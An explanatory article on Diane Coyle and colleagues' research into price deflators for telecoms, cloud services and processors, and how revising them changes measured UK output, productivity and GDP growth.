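# Diane Coyle's work on price indices for telecoms, cloud and computing services

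## How price indices shape measured growth

Diane Coyle is an economist at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. She and several co-authors have studied whether official statistics understate how fast the prices of telecoms, cloud and computing services have fallen. If so, the statistics also understate how much of these services the economy produces.

Most growth figures rely on a measure of real output, which statisticians calculate by dividing an industry's revenue in current money by a price index called a deflator. Suppose revenue rises by 5% in a year. If prices fell by 2%, real output rose by about 7% (1.05 ÷ 0.98). If prices fell by 20%, it rose by about 31% (1.05 ÷ 0.80). Revenue and hours worked are the same in both cases, so the whole difference appears in labour productivity, or real output per hour.

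When products change quickly, deflators tend to overstate inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and the basket is usually out of date. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, recall that video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index a decade or so after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%. The index therefore missed the steepest part of the fall. A fixed basket also doesn't account for buyers switching to products that have become cheaper.

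Improvement in existing products causes a second bias. Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output*, give the example of two £1,000 laptops, one sold in 2012 and the other, much faster and with more memory, in 2017. The quality-adjusted price (the price of a constant amount of performance) has fallen, and an index meant to measure real growth should fall with it. Official indices often do not. From 2010 the official US price index for business PCs moved almost exactly in step with the average price that firms paid per machine. Byrne and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this would mean PCs had stopped improving.

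### Three ways of counting quality

Many economists regard hedonic adjustment as the best remedy. Statisticians regress the prices of many models on characteristics such as processor speed, memory and screen resolution to estimate how much each adds to the price. If doubling the memory adds 10% to the price of a laptop, a new laptop with twice the memory at the old price counts as about 9% cheaper. The method needs a lot of data, and according to Abdirahman and colleagues, UK statisticians apply it to goods that make up only 0.39% of the consumption basket. They must also assume that a feature adds as much to the buyer's valuation as it does to the price.

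The choice of characteristics greatly affects the price index. Byrne and colleagues report a study of microprocessors from 2000 to 2013 in which researchers ran the regression once with technical features and once with scores on benchmark tests of real tasks. The index based on benchmark scores fell more than 20 percentage points a year faster.

A unit value index is far simpler. It tracks total revenue divided by total quantity, which for telecoms can be measured in bytes. Engineers find this natural because a network carries bits in the same way whatever the customer does with them. But the average changes when the mix of sales changes. Suppose a company sells 1 gigabyte of text messages at £100 a gigabyte and 9 gigabytes of video at £1 a gigabyte. Its average price is £10.90. If it sells the same quantity of messages and 99 gigabytes of video the next year, the average drops to £1.99 and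 the index falls by 82%, even though neither price has changed.

If customers have moved from texts to an app that delivers the same message for a fraction of the cost, that fall reflects a real price cut, which an index that tracks texts and data separately will miss. If they are using the data to watch films, they have bought a different service and the fall is spurious. Abdirahman and colleagues therefore treat a unit value index as reliable only when the units are nearly interchangeable. Their estimate of the fall in UK telecoms prices between 2010 and 2017 ranges from 37% to 96%, depending on the method.

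The third remedy is to measure performance directly, without using the list of features. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used it to track the cost of computation (the price of computing equipment divided by its measured performance) from pencil and paper to the PCs of 2006.

He began with a unit of performance. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe the version in his earlier, 2001 draft as standardised operations per second: start from the number of instructions that a machine executes each second, allow for the kind of instruction, and convert to words of 32 bits. The 2007 article uses the name "computations per second" and gives a score of one to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test spans 150 years, so Nordhaus chained several together. Addition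 time served for the early calculators and suites of benchmark programs for modern machines. In between came formulas such as this one, by the computer scientist Hans Moravec:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

In Moravec's formula, the numerator represents the information handled in one operation. The denominator is the average time an operation takes, with additions weighted seven times as heavily as multiplications. To check the chained index, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation. The chained index had put the figure at 410 billion, which is close for a chain of that length.

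Nordhaus then turned the purchase price into a yearly cost of capital. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer costs $200 a year on these assumptions, or 10 cents for each hour of use, before operating costs. Dividing the hourly cost by performance gives the cost of computation. If next year's $1,000 machine is twice as fast, the capital cost of a given calculation halves. The assumed rates are crude, as he conceded, but because they stay constant, they affect the level of the series much more than its trend.

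Nordhaus rejected hedonics for this purpose. As Coyle and Hampton summarise his case, a hedonic regression adjusts linearly for a fixed set of inputs, such as memory or clock speed, but the features that determine performance change over time and their marginal prices can change non-linearly. He also lacked long-run data. Of the six characteristics that one study found most important to computer users in 1999, he could trace only two back more than a few decades.

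His prices fell much faster than the official ones. Relative to general inflation, the price of computer power fell by about 40% a year between 1969 and 2005. The official US index for computers and peripherals fell by about 17% a year over nearly the same period. As logarithmic rates, these declines are 50.7% and 18.7%.

Not all of that gap is official error. A computer's price covers more than its ability to calculate. Nordhaus gives the example of an $809 Dell with a $218 processor. The other $591 paid for the hard drive, ports, software and assembly, whose prices he thought unlikely to be falling as fast. Benchmarks also have faults. None of those he examined weights its tasks by economic importance, and one widely used suite includes quantum chromodynamics, which is not a common use of a home PC. When he compared two benchmarks on the same 30 machines over eleven months, one showed an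 improvement of 24% a year and the other 38%.

### Why it matters who buys the service

A better deflator changes the measured output of the industry that sells a service, but its effect on gross domestic product (GDP) depends on who buys the service.

GDP is roughly the sum of every industry's gross value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it buys in. Under double deflation, statisticians adjust the output and the bought-in inputs with separate price indices. In a hypothetical economy with two firms, a cloud company buys in nothing and sells £100 of computing to a retailer, which sells £500 of goods to households. Statisticians first believe the price of cloud computing has not changed, then discover that it fell by 20%. All revenues stay the same.

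| Real terms, £ | Cloud price unchanged | Cloud price down 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's output | 100 | 125 |
| Retailer's output | 500 | 500 |
| Retailer's bought-in computing | 100 | 125 |
| Retailer's value added | 400 | 375 |
| GDP | 500 | 500 |

Correcting the deflators on both sides of the sale makes the cloud company look more productive and the retailer less so, by the same amount. If statisticians revise only the seller's deflator, GDP rises by a spurious £25.

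If the cloud company had sold directly to households, no other firm's inputs would have risen, and the extra £25 would have added to GDP. The same is true of exports. A lower price for imports reduces measured GDP, because it raises the real quantity that statisticians subtract.

Much digital output goes to other firms. In 2013, other producers used up 75% of the output of US computer manufacturing, 44% of that of the information sector and 43% of that of computer services, according to input-output tables cited in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). By contrast, equipment that firms buy as investment counts as final output, so correcting its price raises GDP, but it also raises the measured capital stock. Labour productivity therefore improves by more than total factor productivity, the part of growth that neither labour nor capital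 explains.

### The dispute over the productivity slowdown

These technical questions became a public argument in the mid-2010s. US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and cloud computing spread over the second period, and several economists suspected that the statistics were missing the gains. British officials had similar doubts. Abdirahman and colleagues cite Charles Bean's 2016 review of UK economic statistics among the reports suggesting that official deflators understated the fall in digital prices, and so may have understated growth.

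Byrne and colleagues, working at the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund, accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. By their figures, productivity growth in the US business sector fell from 3.26% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.44% in 2004–14. Had productivity kept growing at the earlier rate, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher. They rebuilt the price indices for information technology. After 2004 the official index for computers and peripherals fell by 6.6% a year and their alternative by 18.6%, an error of 12 percentage points, up from 8 in the decade before.

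Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if it understates growth by more than it used to. In the United States it understated growth by less after 2004, because domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. Correcting the prices of this equipment added 0.27 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 2004 and only 0.13 points after. With rougher corrections for software, specialised equipment and intangible investment such as training and branding, the additions rose to 0.49 and 0.18 points. Together, the corrections widened the slowdown from about 1.8 points to about 2.1.

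Byrne and colleagues also tested an assumption that favoured the other side: that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official figures showed, but only after 2004. This assumption added about 0.1 percentage points to growth. Allowing for better internet access, the adjustment closest to Coyle's telecoms work, added about 0.04 points a year after 2004, compared with 0.01 before.

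Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, reached the same conclusion by other methods. He estimated the output lost to the slowdown at $3 trillion or more. The 2016 working paper, with data to the third quarter of 2015, had used $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person, and its detailed tests compared that earlier figure with several kinds of evidence.

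One of Syverson's tests compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in all but Spain of the 30 countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how large the digital industries were. If badly measured digital goods were the cause, the most digital economies should have slowed the most. Another test used published estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers beyond what they pay for it. The highest, which Syverson extended by valuing all leisure time at the average after-tax wage, was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. He also looked at national income, which should exceed measured GDP if firms pay workers to make things that they then give away. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and the extra income was profit rather than wages.

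Syverson's most direct test of the deflators was to calculate how wrong they would have to be to account for the whole $2.7 trillion. In official figures, prices for computer manufacturing, the information sector and computer services combined fell by about 15% between 2004 and 2015, but they would have had to fall by 65% to account for that amount.

A fall of that size is unremarkable for computing alone, since Nordhaus's series dropped as far in about two years. But Syverson's group also includes publishing, film and broadcasting, which had no comparable fall in production costs. A good part of the group's output also goes to other firms, where double deflation cancels much of the effect on GDP. His calculation makes it very hard to blame the deflators for the whole slowdown, but it does not rule out large errors in particular industries.

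Coyle's later work is consistent with this. Coyle and Hampton extended the computing series to 2022, found that prices had kept falling rapidly, and concluded that computing power was not what held productivity back. The older evidence from Byrne and colleagues is strongest for hardware, but by 2014 about 68% of US investment in information technology was going into software and specialised equipment, whose prices they considered much less certain.

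## Telecoms prices and the change to UK statistics, 2017 to 2022

Syverson's calculation did not rule out large errors in individual industries, and British telecoms seemed to have one. UK data use rose by nearly 2,300% between 2010 and 2017, yet in official figures the industry's real gross value added fell by 8% between 2010 and 2016. Abdirahman and colleagues note that telecoms went from being one of the two UK industries with the fastest productivity growth before the 2008 recession to one of the two with the biggest decline after it.

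This made little sense to engineers. Between 1980 and 2015 the data rate of widely installed fibre systems rose about a million times, while the cost of a fibre network, mostly installation, had changed little in recent years. Coyle's co-authors included Will Stewart, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Richard Heys, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produced the figures in question. They had made a first attempt before Coyle joined them. *A Comparison of Approaches to Deflating Telecoms Services Output* (Abdirahman, Heys and Stewart, 2017) put the fall in prices from 2010 to 2015 at between 35% and 90%.

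The ONS deflator, by contrast, rose by about 3% between 2010 and 2017, while the industry's revenue fell by about 6%. Dividing revenue by the deflator gives a fall in real output of about 9%, so the deflator alone was enough to produce the puzzle.

About two-thirds of this deflator was a consumer price index and one-third a producer price index for sales to businesses. The consumer part covered equipment as well as services, and it used retail prices, which include taxes and shops' margins. To price mobile contracts, statisticians took profiles of typical users and looked up the cheapest suitable tariff for each. The cheapest tariff often ran on old technology, so the index could miss price cuts on a newer network even after most customers had moved to it. The producer part covered calls and texts but not broadband or mobile data.

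### Two ways to add data

Abdirahman and colleagues built two replacements. Option A drops the consumer index, extends the existing producer index to households and adds fixed and mobile data. For each service, they divided revenue by quantity to get a price per minute, text or gigabyte. They then averaged the yearly price changes, weighting each service by its share of revenue, and linked the years into a chain. In the 2020 article, Option A fell by 37% between 2010 and 2017. In *Telecoms Deflators*, Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2022) restated the fall as 51%, mainly because they had changed the index formula. Such a large revision from a technical choice is a reason to treat all these estimates as approximate.

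Even a 51% fall is small compared with the fall in the price of data. The weights in the 2022 article imply that revenue from fixed broadband data roughly doubled, from £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion, while traffic rose 25-fold, so the price per gigabyte fell by about 92%. But Option A also counts line rental as a service, with the number of lines as its quantity. The average price of a residential line rose 36%, from £137 in 2010 to £186 in 2017. Access charges like these made up at least 40% of fixed-line revenue throughout, which limited the fall in the index.

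Option B starts from the engineers' view that a network sells one thing, the transport of data. A voice call takes 32 kilobits a second in each direction, or 480 kilobytes a minute. A text takes 140 bytes, one for each character of a full-length message. The authors convert all calls and texts at these rates, add them to broadband and mobile data, and divide the industry's total revenue by the total number of bytes:

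- 2010: £40.5 billion ÷ 2,553 petabytes = £15.86 per gigabyte
- 2017: £38.1 billion ÷ 61,254 petabytes = £0.62 per gigabyte

Revenue fell by 6%, volume rose 24-fold and the price per byte fell by 96%.

The authors had to extrapolate data traffic for 2010 from later years, and their revenue figures include wholesale and corporate services whose traffic they could not count. Neither gap is likely to matter much beside a 24-fold increase. Leaving out the wholesale and corporate revenue changed the index by at most 2.5 points.

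Options A and B use the same data from Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, so their results differ almost entirely because of the weights. In 2017 data services made up 99.8% of the bytes but only about 40% of the revenue, because calls and texts cost far more per byte. At a penny per text, a gigabyte of texts would cost about £71,000, and at a penny a minute, a gigabyte of calls would cost about £21. Calls and texts therefore have a large revenue weight but almost no volume weight (their share of the bytes carried).

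Economists have met this problem before with medicines. When a cheap generic version of a drug appears, it often takes most of the sales volume, but the original keeps most of the revenue. A price index weighted by revenue then barely falls, even though many patients pay much less for what they regard as nearly the same drug.

### Sharing out line rental and bundles

To narrow the range, the 2022 article changes how Option A treats two kinds of revenue that do not belong to any single service.

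Customers rarely see line rental as a separate price, and some operators have stopped listing it. Abdirahman and colleagues compare it to the cost of a restaurant's kitchen, which diners pay for through the price of the food. They therefore stop treating access as a service and divide its revenue between calls and broadband data. Option A.1 divides it in proportion to the other revenue each brings in, which gives data 43% of the access charges in 2010 and 77% in 2017. Option A.2 divides it in proportion to bytes, which gives data 97% in 2010 and nearly all of it in 2017. In 2010, A.2 moves £4.9 billion of the £5.0 billion in access charges to data, compared with £2.1 billion under A.1. Moving more revenue to data gives more weight in the index to the service whose price is falling fastest.

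Mobile bundles raise the same difficulty. An operator that charges one monthly fee for calls, texts and data does not report how much of the fee pays for each. Options A, A.1 and A.2 assume the same split as in sales outside bundles. Option A.3 splits the bundles by bytes as well.

The last column of the table divides the industry's total revenue by each index to show how much real output it implies.

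| Index | Line rental | Mobile bundles | Price change, 2010–17 | Real output in 2017 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old deflator | – | – | +3% | 91 |
| Option A (2022 version) | Separate service | Split as outside bundles | −51% | 192 |
| Option A.1 | Shared out by revenue | Split as outside bundles | −64% | 261 |
| Option A.2 | Shared out by bytes | Split as outside bundles | −73% | 348 |
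| Option A.3 | Shared out by bytes | Split by bytes | −85% | 627 |
| Option B | All revenue divided by all bytes | All revenue divided by all bytes | −96% | 2,400 |

Abdirahman and colleagues recommend A.2 and warn against A.3, at least until someone has studied bundles further. Splitting bundles by bytes implies that the industry earned about £60,000 from bundled texts in 2017, when customers spent £642 million on texts outside their bundles. The figures for calls are less extreme but also hard to believe, at £423 million inside bundles and £1.6 billion outside.

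The alternative is not very convincing either, because data brought in only 43% of mobile revenue outside bundles in 2017, and people who choose a bundle probably do so largely for the data. The right split for bundles should lie between the two, and the authors accept that A.2 may still understate the fall in prices.

In a July 2020 working version, Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues (2020) gave the range for the new options as 58% to 84%, compared with 64% to 85% in the published article.

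### What a byte is worth

The authors treat Options A and B as upper and lower bounds on an ideal index, which would track the cost of keeping a customer equally well off. The usefulness of the lower bound depends on how interchangeable bytes are.

In the theory set out in the 2022 article, a customer uses *q* bytes at a price of *p* each, and each byte delivers an amount *z* of communication. The customer cares about the total communication, *z* × *q*, so the price that matters is *p* ÷ *z*. If better compression doubles *z*, this effective price halves, even though the price per byte has not changed.

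Option B in effect assumes that *z* never changes and is the same for every service. Compression breaks this assumption and makes the true fall in price larger than the fall per byte. Video also breaks it, but makes the true fall smaller. A film in higher resolution may take four times as many bytes without being worth four times as much to the viewer, yet the index still records a price cut. Since video and other heavy uses can increase traffic so easily, the 96% looks much more like a measure of how efficiently networks move data than of what customers gained.

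The ONS had the same worry about connection speeds. In January 2018 it asked whether 40-megabit broadband was twice as valuable as 20-megabit broadband and answered "Probably not", according to *ONS Re-examines Impact of Telecoms Services on the UK Economy* (2018), an article from the British broadband news site ISPreview.

Studies that used hedonic adjustment also point to smaller falls. Abdirahman and colleagues cite one of more than 1,500 US broadband prices from 2004 to 2009, which found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about 3% to 10% over the whole period. Another, covering 2004 to 2007, found that adjusting for bandwidth made little difference. Abdirahman and colleagues respond that such studies rely on advertised speeds, which can stay the same while actual speeds improve, and leave out coverage, delay and data caps. These faults are real, but they do not show that a complete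 hedonic index would fall by anything like 96%, and nobody has built one for the UK.

Revenue weights have their own weakness when services are sold in bundles. Economists usually defend these weights by arguing that what people pay for a service reflects what it is worth to them, which requires a separate price for each service. Customers pay a single price for a bundle. By the time of the 2022 article, 79% of fixed-line contracts in the UK were bundles, up from 39% in 2009. When an operator assigns part of a monthly fee to calls and part to data, perhaps to satisfy a regulator, the shares reflect its accounting choices rather than prices customers agreed to.

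Habit may also keep the old prices high. Every smartphone comes with the operator's calling and texting apps, which reach anyone with a phone number, whereas WhatsApp was useful only once enough people had joined. If customers gradually move to the cheaper service, the two kinds of weights should converge. Data's share of mobile revenue rose from about 20% to 43% between 2010 and 2017. Abdirahman and colleagues saw this as evidence that the weights were converging, but in 2020 they still thought it too early to recommend a switch to Option B.

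The direction of the error in the old deflator is therefore much better established than its size. With revenue weights throughout, adding the missing data services and dropping the consumer index is enough to turn a 3% rise into a fall of a third or more.

### Does it change GDP?

A large measurement error in telecoms might still matter little for the whole economy. In *Can potential mismeasurement of the digital economy explain the post-crisis slowdown*, an OECD working paper, Ahmad, Ribarsky and Reinsdorf (2017) concluded that any mismeasurement was too small to explain the slowdown. They added that their analysis covered only the past and that the effects could grow.

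Countries with much the same technology report very different price changes. *Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy* (Ahmad 2018) shows official communication prices between 2010 and 2015 rising by nearly 3% a year in the UK and falling by more than 3% a year in Australia and France. (The UK series is evidently not the ONS output deflator, which was nearly flat.) Ahmad and his co-authors applied some countries' deflators to others to test how much these differences could affect GDP growth. With alternative prices for communication services and information technology, annual growth rose by about 0.2 percentage points in most countries and 0.4 in Belgium.

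Abdirahman and colleagues replied that if every country's deflator is biased upwards, replacing one with another will not reveal the bias they share. This reply is sound. Option A.2 implies that UK prices fell by about 17% a year, and a borrowed deflator that falls by a few per cent a year would miss most of that decline. The effect on GDP is not necessarily large, however, because it also depends on who buys the service.

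In Blue Book 2021, that year's edition of the UK national accounts, the ONS replaced the old telecoms deflator with Option A.1, which shares out line rental by revenue. This is a more cautious index than Option A.2, which Abdirahman and colleagues recommend. According to Total Telecom's *ONS error sees growth of telecoms sector grossly underestimated for 20 years*, the estimated fall in telecoms prices since the 1990s went from around 50% to closer to 95%.

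In an article on labour productivity, the ONS (2021) raised its estimate of growth in telecoms output per hour between 1997 and 2018 from 5.7% a year to over 25%. Over 21 years, the old rate compounds to about a threefold increase and the new one to more than a hundredfold. The ONS acknowledged that the new estimate implies very low productivity in 1997, which it attributed to the speed of technological progress since then.

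The new telecoms deflator explains only part of the revision, because Blue Book 2021 also introduced double deflation. A fall of 50% over 20 years is about 3% a year, and a fall of 95% is about 14%. By this rough calculation, the new deflator alone would have raised growth in the industry's real value added from 1998 to 2018 from the 6.8% a year in the old accounts to about 20%. In its article on industry output, the ONS put it at 27%. The remaining seven points or so must come from the other changes, and double deflation is a likely source. The prices of what telecoms firms buy in did not fall nearly as fast as the prices of what they sell, so their value added grew faster than their output.

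Lower growth in the industries that buy telecoms services offset much of this gain. These services make up about 2% of the goods and services that UK industries buy in, and closer to 5% in finance and insurance. Estimated growth in finance and insurance between 1998 and 2007 was revised down from 7.3% a year to 5.0%, although new survey data on financial firms also contributed.

In 2018 Heys expected "little or no impact" on GDP because the ONS would offset any output it added to telecoms by deducting the same amount from the industries that buy it. However, *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics*, a 2026 summary of the work's impact by the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), the research centre behind the project, credits the new deflator with adding around 0.2% a year to UK GDP and raising growth in 2018–19 from 1.3% to 1.5%. In the same summary Heys says the work "directly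 contributed to higher recorded GDP growth".

The two positions can be reconciled. Heys's reasoning holds for sales between businesses, and ISPreview reported in 2018 that the ONS was then looking only at the prices businesses paid. But the deflator the ONS adopted also covers households, and extra output sold to them adds to GDP. Option A.1 fell by about 14% a year between 2010 and 2017, while the old deflator rose by less than half a per cent. If households spend the equivalent of 1% of GDP on telecoms, using Option A.1 instead of the old deflator for that spending would add about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth.

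ESCoE's figure of 0.2 percentage points is plausible in size, but the official revisions do not show the effect of the telecoms deflator separately. The ONS raised average GDP growth for 2010 to 2019 from 1.8% a year to 2.0% and named two causes, the telecoms deflator and the new survey of financial firms. Its overview of the changes (ONS, 2021) gives the earlier figure as 1.8% in one place and 1.9% in another, so even the combined revision may be nearer to 0.1 points. ESCoE's figure would leave nothing for the financial survey to explain unless other changes lowered growth. Double deflation is unlikely to explain the revision, because the ONS found that it mostly moved value added between industries.

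The ONS lowered its estimate of average growth for 1998 to 2007 from 2.9% to 2.7%, despite the steep fall in telecoms prices. It attributed the cut mainly to a better deflator for clothing and to closer matching of its figures for production and spending. The revisions lowered growth before the financial crisis and raised it afterwards, which made the British productivity slowdown slightly smaller. In the United States, corrections by Byrne and colleagues had made the slowdown larger. The change was much bigger within telecoms, which earlier research had identified as one of two industries contributing disproportionately to the British slowdown. The industry's growth after the crisis is much closer to its growth before the crisis in the new figures.

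Statistics Netherlands is now reviewing the research for an update of its own producer price index for services, planned for 2028.

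## The cost of cloud services and processors, 2018 to 2023

While the telecoms work was still going on, Coyle began to study cloud computing, the rental of processing power, storage and software over a network. Amazon opened its cloud business to the public in 2006, and by 2020 just over half of British businesses were buying some cloud services. Coyle and Nguyen (2020) argued in *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics* that official deflators were also missing a rapid fall in cloud prices. The evidence is thinner than for telecoms because cloud companies publish their prices but not how much they sell of each product, so researchers cannot weight the prices properly.

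### Pricing a rented computer

In *Cloud Computing and National Accounting* (2018), Coyle and Nguyen built price indices for Amazon's cloud services in the UK. The basic product is an hour's use of a virtual machine, which is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer.

According to ESCoE's *Measurement issues in the digital economy*, the authors combined published prices with price lists that Amazon shared with them. They measured quality by how many floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) each core, or processing unit, of a chip can do per second. If a core does 25% more operations per second at the same hourly price, the quality-adjusted price falls by 20%.

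Prices fell even without adjusting for quality, and faster with the adjustment. ESCoE puts the quality-adjusted fall at up to 5.5% a quarter, which would come to about 20% over a full year. But Coyle and Hampton, who later extended the index, say prices fell steeply when Microsoft entered the market in 2014 and then levelled off.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, used hedonic adjustment and found a similar pattern in the United States. They collected 4,079 of Amazon's posted prices for virtual machines in 55 configurations. For each pair of consecutive quarters, they regressed the logarithm of the price on processor power, memory, storage, operating system and region, plus a variable marking the second quarter. The coefficient on that variable is the price change that the characteristics do not explain. Running a separate regression for each pair allows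 the value of a characteristic such as memory to change over time, which addresses one of Nordhaus's objections to hedonics.

By their figures, the price of computing fell by 5% a year up to the end of 2013 and by 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016. The annual decline went from 3% to 23% for databases and from 12% to 25% for storage.

The measured rate of decline in computing prices depends heavily on the dates chosen, because Amazon rarely changed its prices. Almost all the fall after 2013 came in two quarters, with drops of 28% at the start of 2014 and 13% at the start of 2016. The published index falls by 14.5% a year when measured from the last quarter of 2013, but by only 5% a year when measured from the next quarter, after the first drop.

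In that first drop, Amazon replaced most of its virtual machines with much better ones at similar prices, so an index of posted prices would have shown little change. Microsoft began posting its own prices at about the same time, and Byrne, Corrado and Sichel suspect that Amazon was responding. If so, part of the fall came from lower profit margins. A deflator should still include that part, but it is not evidence that the technology was improving faster.

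The US index covers only on-demand rental, which requires no advance commitment. Customers who reserve capacity or buy in bulk pay less, and as they move to such deals their costs fall faster than the index. Amazon may also not be typical. *Appendix F*, from the UK government's investigation of the British cloud market, reports that most of the products behind Microsoft's five largest services became cheaper in real terms, but a significant share became more expensive and some more than doubled in price. Investigators could not run the same analysis for Amazon because its data were not comparable.

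Coyle and Hampton extended the UK index to the end of 2022 for two popular sizes of virtual machine. Hampton (2023) reports in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* that performance-adjusted prices were by then less than a tenth of their level a decade earlier. That is an average fall of more than 20% a year, although the decline slowed after the mid-2010s.

The performance figures for this update come from Amazon's press releases. A company announcing a new product has an incentive to quote its best results, and many customers will not need the extra speed. The US index also uses Amazon's own rating of processor power, but in that index the regression determines how much a higher rating is worth. Coyle and Hampton themselves cite a software price index by Fleming in which the price of cloud use by US businesses was broadly flat in recent years. The evidence for large price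 falls is therefore stronger up to 2016 than afterwards.

### From investment to bought-in services

Cloud computing also changes where spending appears in the national accounts. A server that a retailer buys counts as investment, but computing it rents counts as a bought-in service, which reduces the retailer's value added. *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023), guidance for national statisticians from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, treats nearly all cloud services as bought-in services, apart from storage that households buy.

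Suppose a retailer sells £500 of goods a year and buys £20 of servers from a domestic manufacturer. GDP is £520, of which £20 is investment. The retailer then stops buying servers and rents the same computing from a cloud company for £20 a year. Cloud companies often use their servers twice as intensively as other firms, so this one needs to buy only £10 of servers to provide the service. The retailer's value added falls from £500 to £480, the cloud company adds £20 and the manufacturer adds £10. GDP falls to £510, although the retailer uses as much computing as before and shoppers buy the same goods.

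Firms' weak investment in computers is therefore a poor guide to how much computing they use. In the United States, the real stock of computer hardware in the industry group that includes cloud providers grew by 25% a year in the decade to 2019, against 2.3% in other industries. It is less clear how far cloud services replace customers' own investment. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, describe the evidence as scarce and mixed. In an LSE Business Review blog post, Coyle and Nguyen speculate that new cloud customers keep their old equipment as a backup, which would temporarily duplicate investment across the economy.

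Some of the cloud companies' investment may also go unrecorded. Google and others build servers from components, and Byrne, Corrado and Sichel believe US statisticians treat many of these components as supplies that the companies use up. They estimate the missing investment at $58 billion in 2015, or 0.32% of GDP. Including it would raise annual growth in IT equipment spending between 2007 and 2015 by about 2 percentage points, but annual growth in nominal GDP by only 0.03 points.

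Since most cloud customers are firms, a better cloud deflator would probably change the figures for individual industries more than it would change GDP. Coyle and Nguyen also warn about estimates of total factor productivity, because when a firm stops buying servers, its measured capital stock shrinks even though its use of computing may be growing.

### From benchmark scores to a price index

Cloud prices depend on competition and Amazon's pricing decisions as well as hardware. For their main series, Coyle and Hampton instead studied the central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a computer, and extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022.

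They took performance scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer vendors. SPEC times computers on real programs, and its 2017 suite includes route planning, video compression and weather forecasting. It scores whole-number (integer) and floating-point calculations separately. For each kind, a speed score measures how fast the computer finishes one task, and a rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time.

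SPEC has changed its programs, so scores from its 2000, 2006 and 2017 suites are on different scales. To link them, the authors used computers tested on more than one suite. A Cisco server scored 83 for integer speed on the 2006 suite and 9.86 on the 2017 suite, so they multiplied every 2017-suite score by 83 ÷ 9.86, or about 8.4. This assumes that the ratio between the two scores is the same for every computer. SPEC warns that no universal formula converts one version's scores into another's.

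They then matched the scores to release prices from three websites, including old pages saved by the Internet Archive. For a computer with several chips, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which probably overstates the cost. The matching reduced the sample from about 25,500 observations across the four scores in the performance regressions to 992 in the price regressions. SPEC's sample also leans towards powerful servers rather than PCs.

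After adjusting prices for inflation and applying Nordhaus's formula for the yearly cost of capital, they fitted this equation to each score:

log₁₀(cost of computation) = a + b₁ × year + b₂ × (years since 2005) + b₃ × (years since 2015)

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates, so the annual change is b₁ before 2005, b₁ + b₂ from 2005 to 2015 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ after that. The first break marks the end of a period, lasting until about 2004, when engineers could fit more transistors into the same area without increasing the power it used. Afterwards heat became a problem, clock speeds stalled and manufacturers added more cores instead.

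Coyle and Hampton print the results as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, which makes the falls look much smaller than they are. For integer rate before 2005 they give 25.4, which means the cost was multiplied by 10^−0.254, or 0.56, each year, a fall of 44%. The equation for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for much of AI, does not state the base, but a second estimate with the base-10 equation gives almost the same figures. The table shows all the rates converted to ordinary percentages.

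| Annual change in cost | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, integer rate | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| CPU, integer speed | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| CPU, floating-point rate | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| CPU, floating-point speed | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| CPU average | −36% | −19% | −3% |
| Official US chip index | −6% | −5% | −3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | −28% | −17% |

Up to 2015, the CPU average fell far faster than the official index. After 2015, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this result depends on the floating-point speed series, in which cost rose by 15% a year. Without that series, the CPU average fell by about 9% a year.

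Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of chips with good floating-point performance. But the increase is suspiciously large. Floating-point speed was still improving by about 14% a year in the full sample. If the chips with known prices improved at the same pace, their prices must have risen by about 30% a year. A shift in the sample towards expensive server chips seems more likely than price rises of that size for comparable chips.

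The results also depend on the choice of break years. In a robustness check with breaks at 2006, 2013 and 2017, the CPU average stops falling between 2013 and 2017, then falls by about 14% a year. The official index falls by about 3% a year in both periods, so it falls faster than the CPU average from 2013 to 2017. With these break years, the gap between the two is significant throughout.

The official index is not an ideal comparison because it covers "other semiconductor devices", including parts such as wafers and heat sinks, rather than processors specifically. The authors also adjust CPU prices for general inflation but do not mention doing so for the official index. If they did not, inflation of around 2% a year explains part of the gap before 2015, and the official index fell slightly faster than the CPU average after 2015. The evidence of understatement is strong for the years before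 2015, when the gap was much too large for inflation to explain, but much weaker for the years after.

### How many computations run on GPUs?

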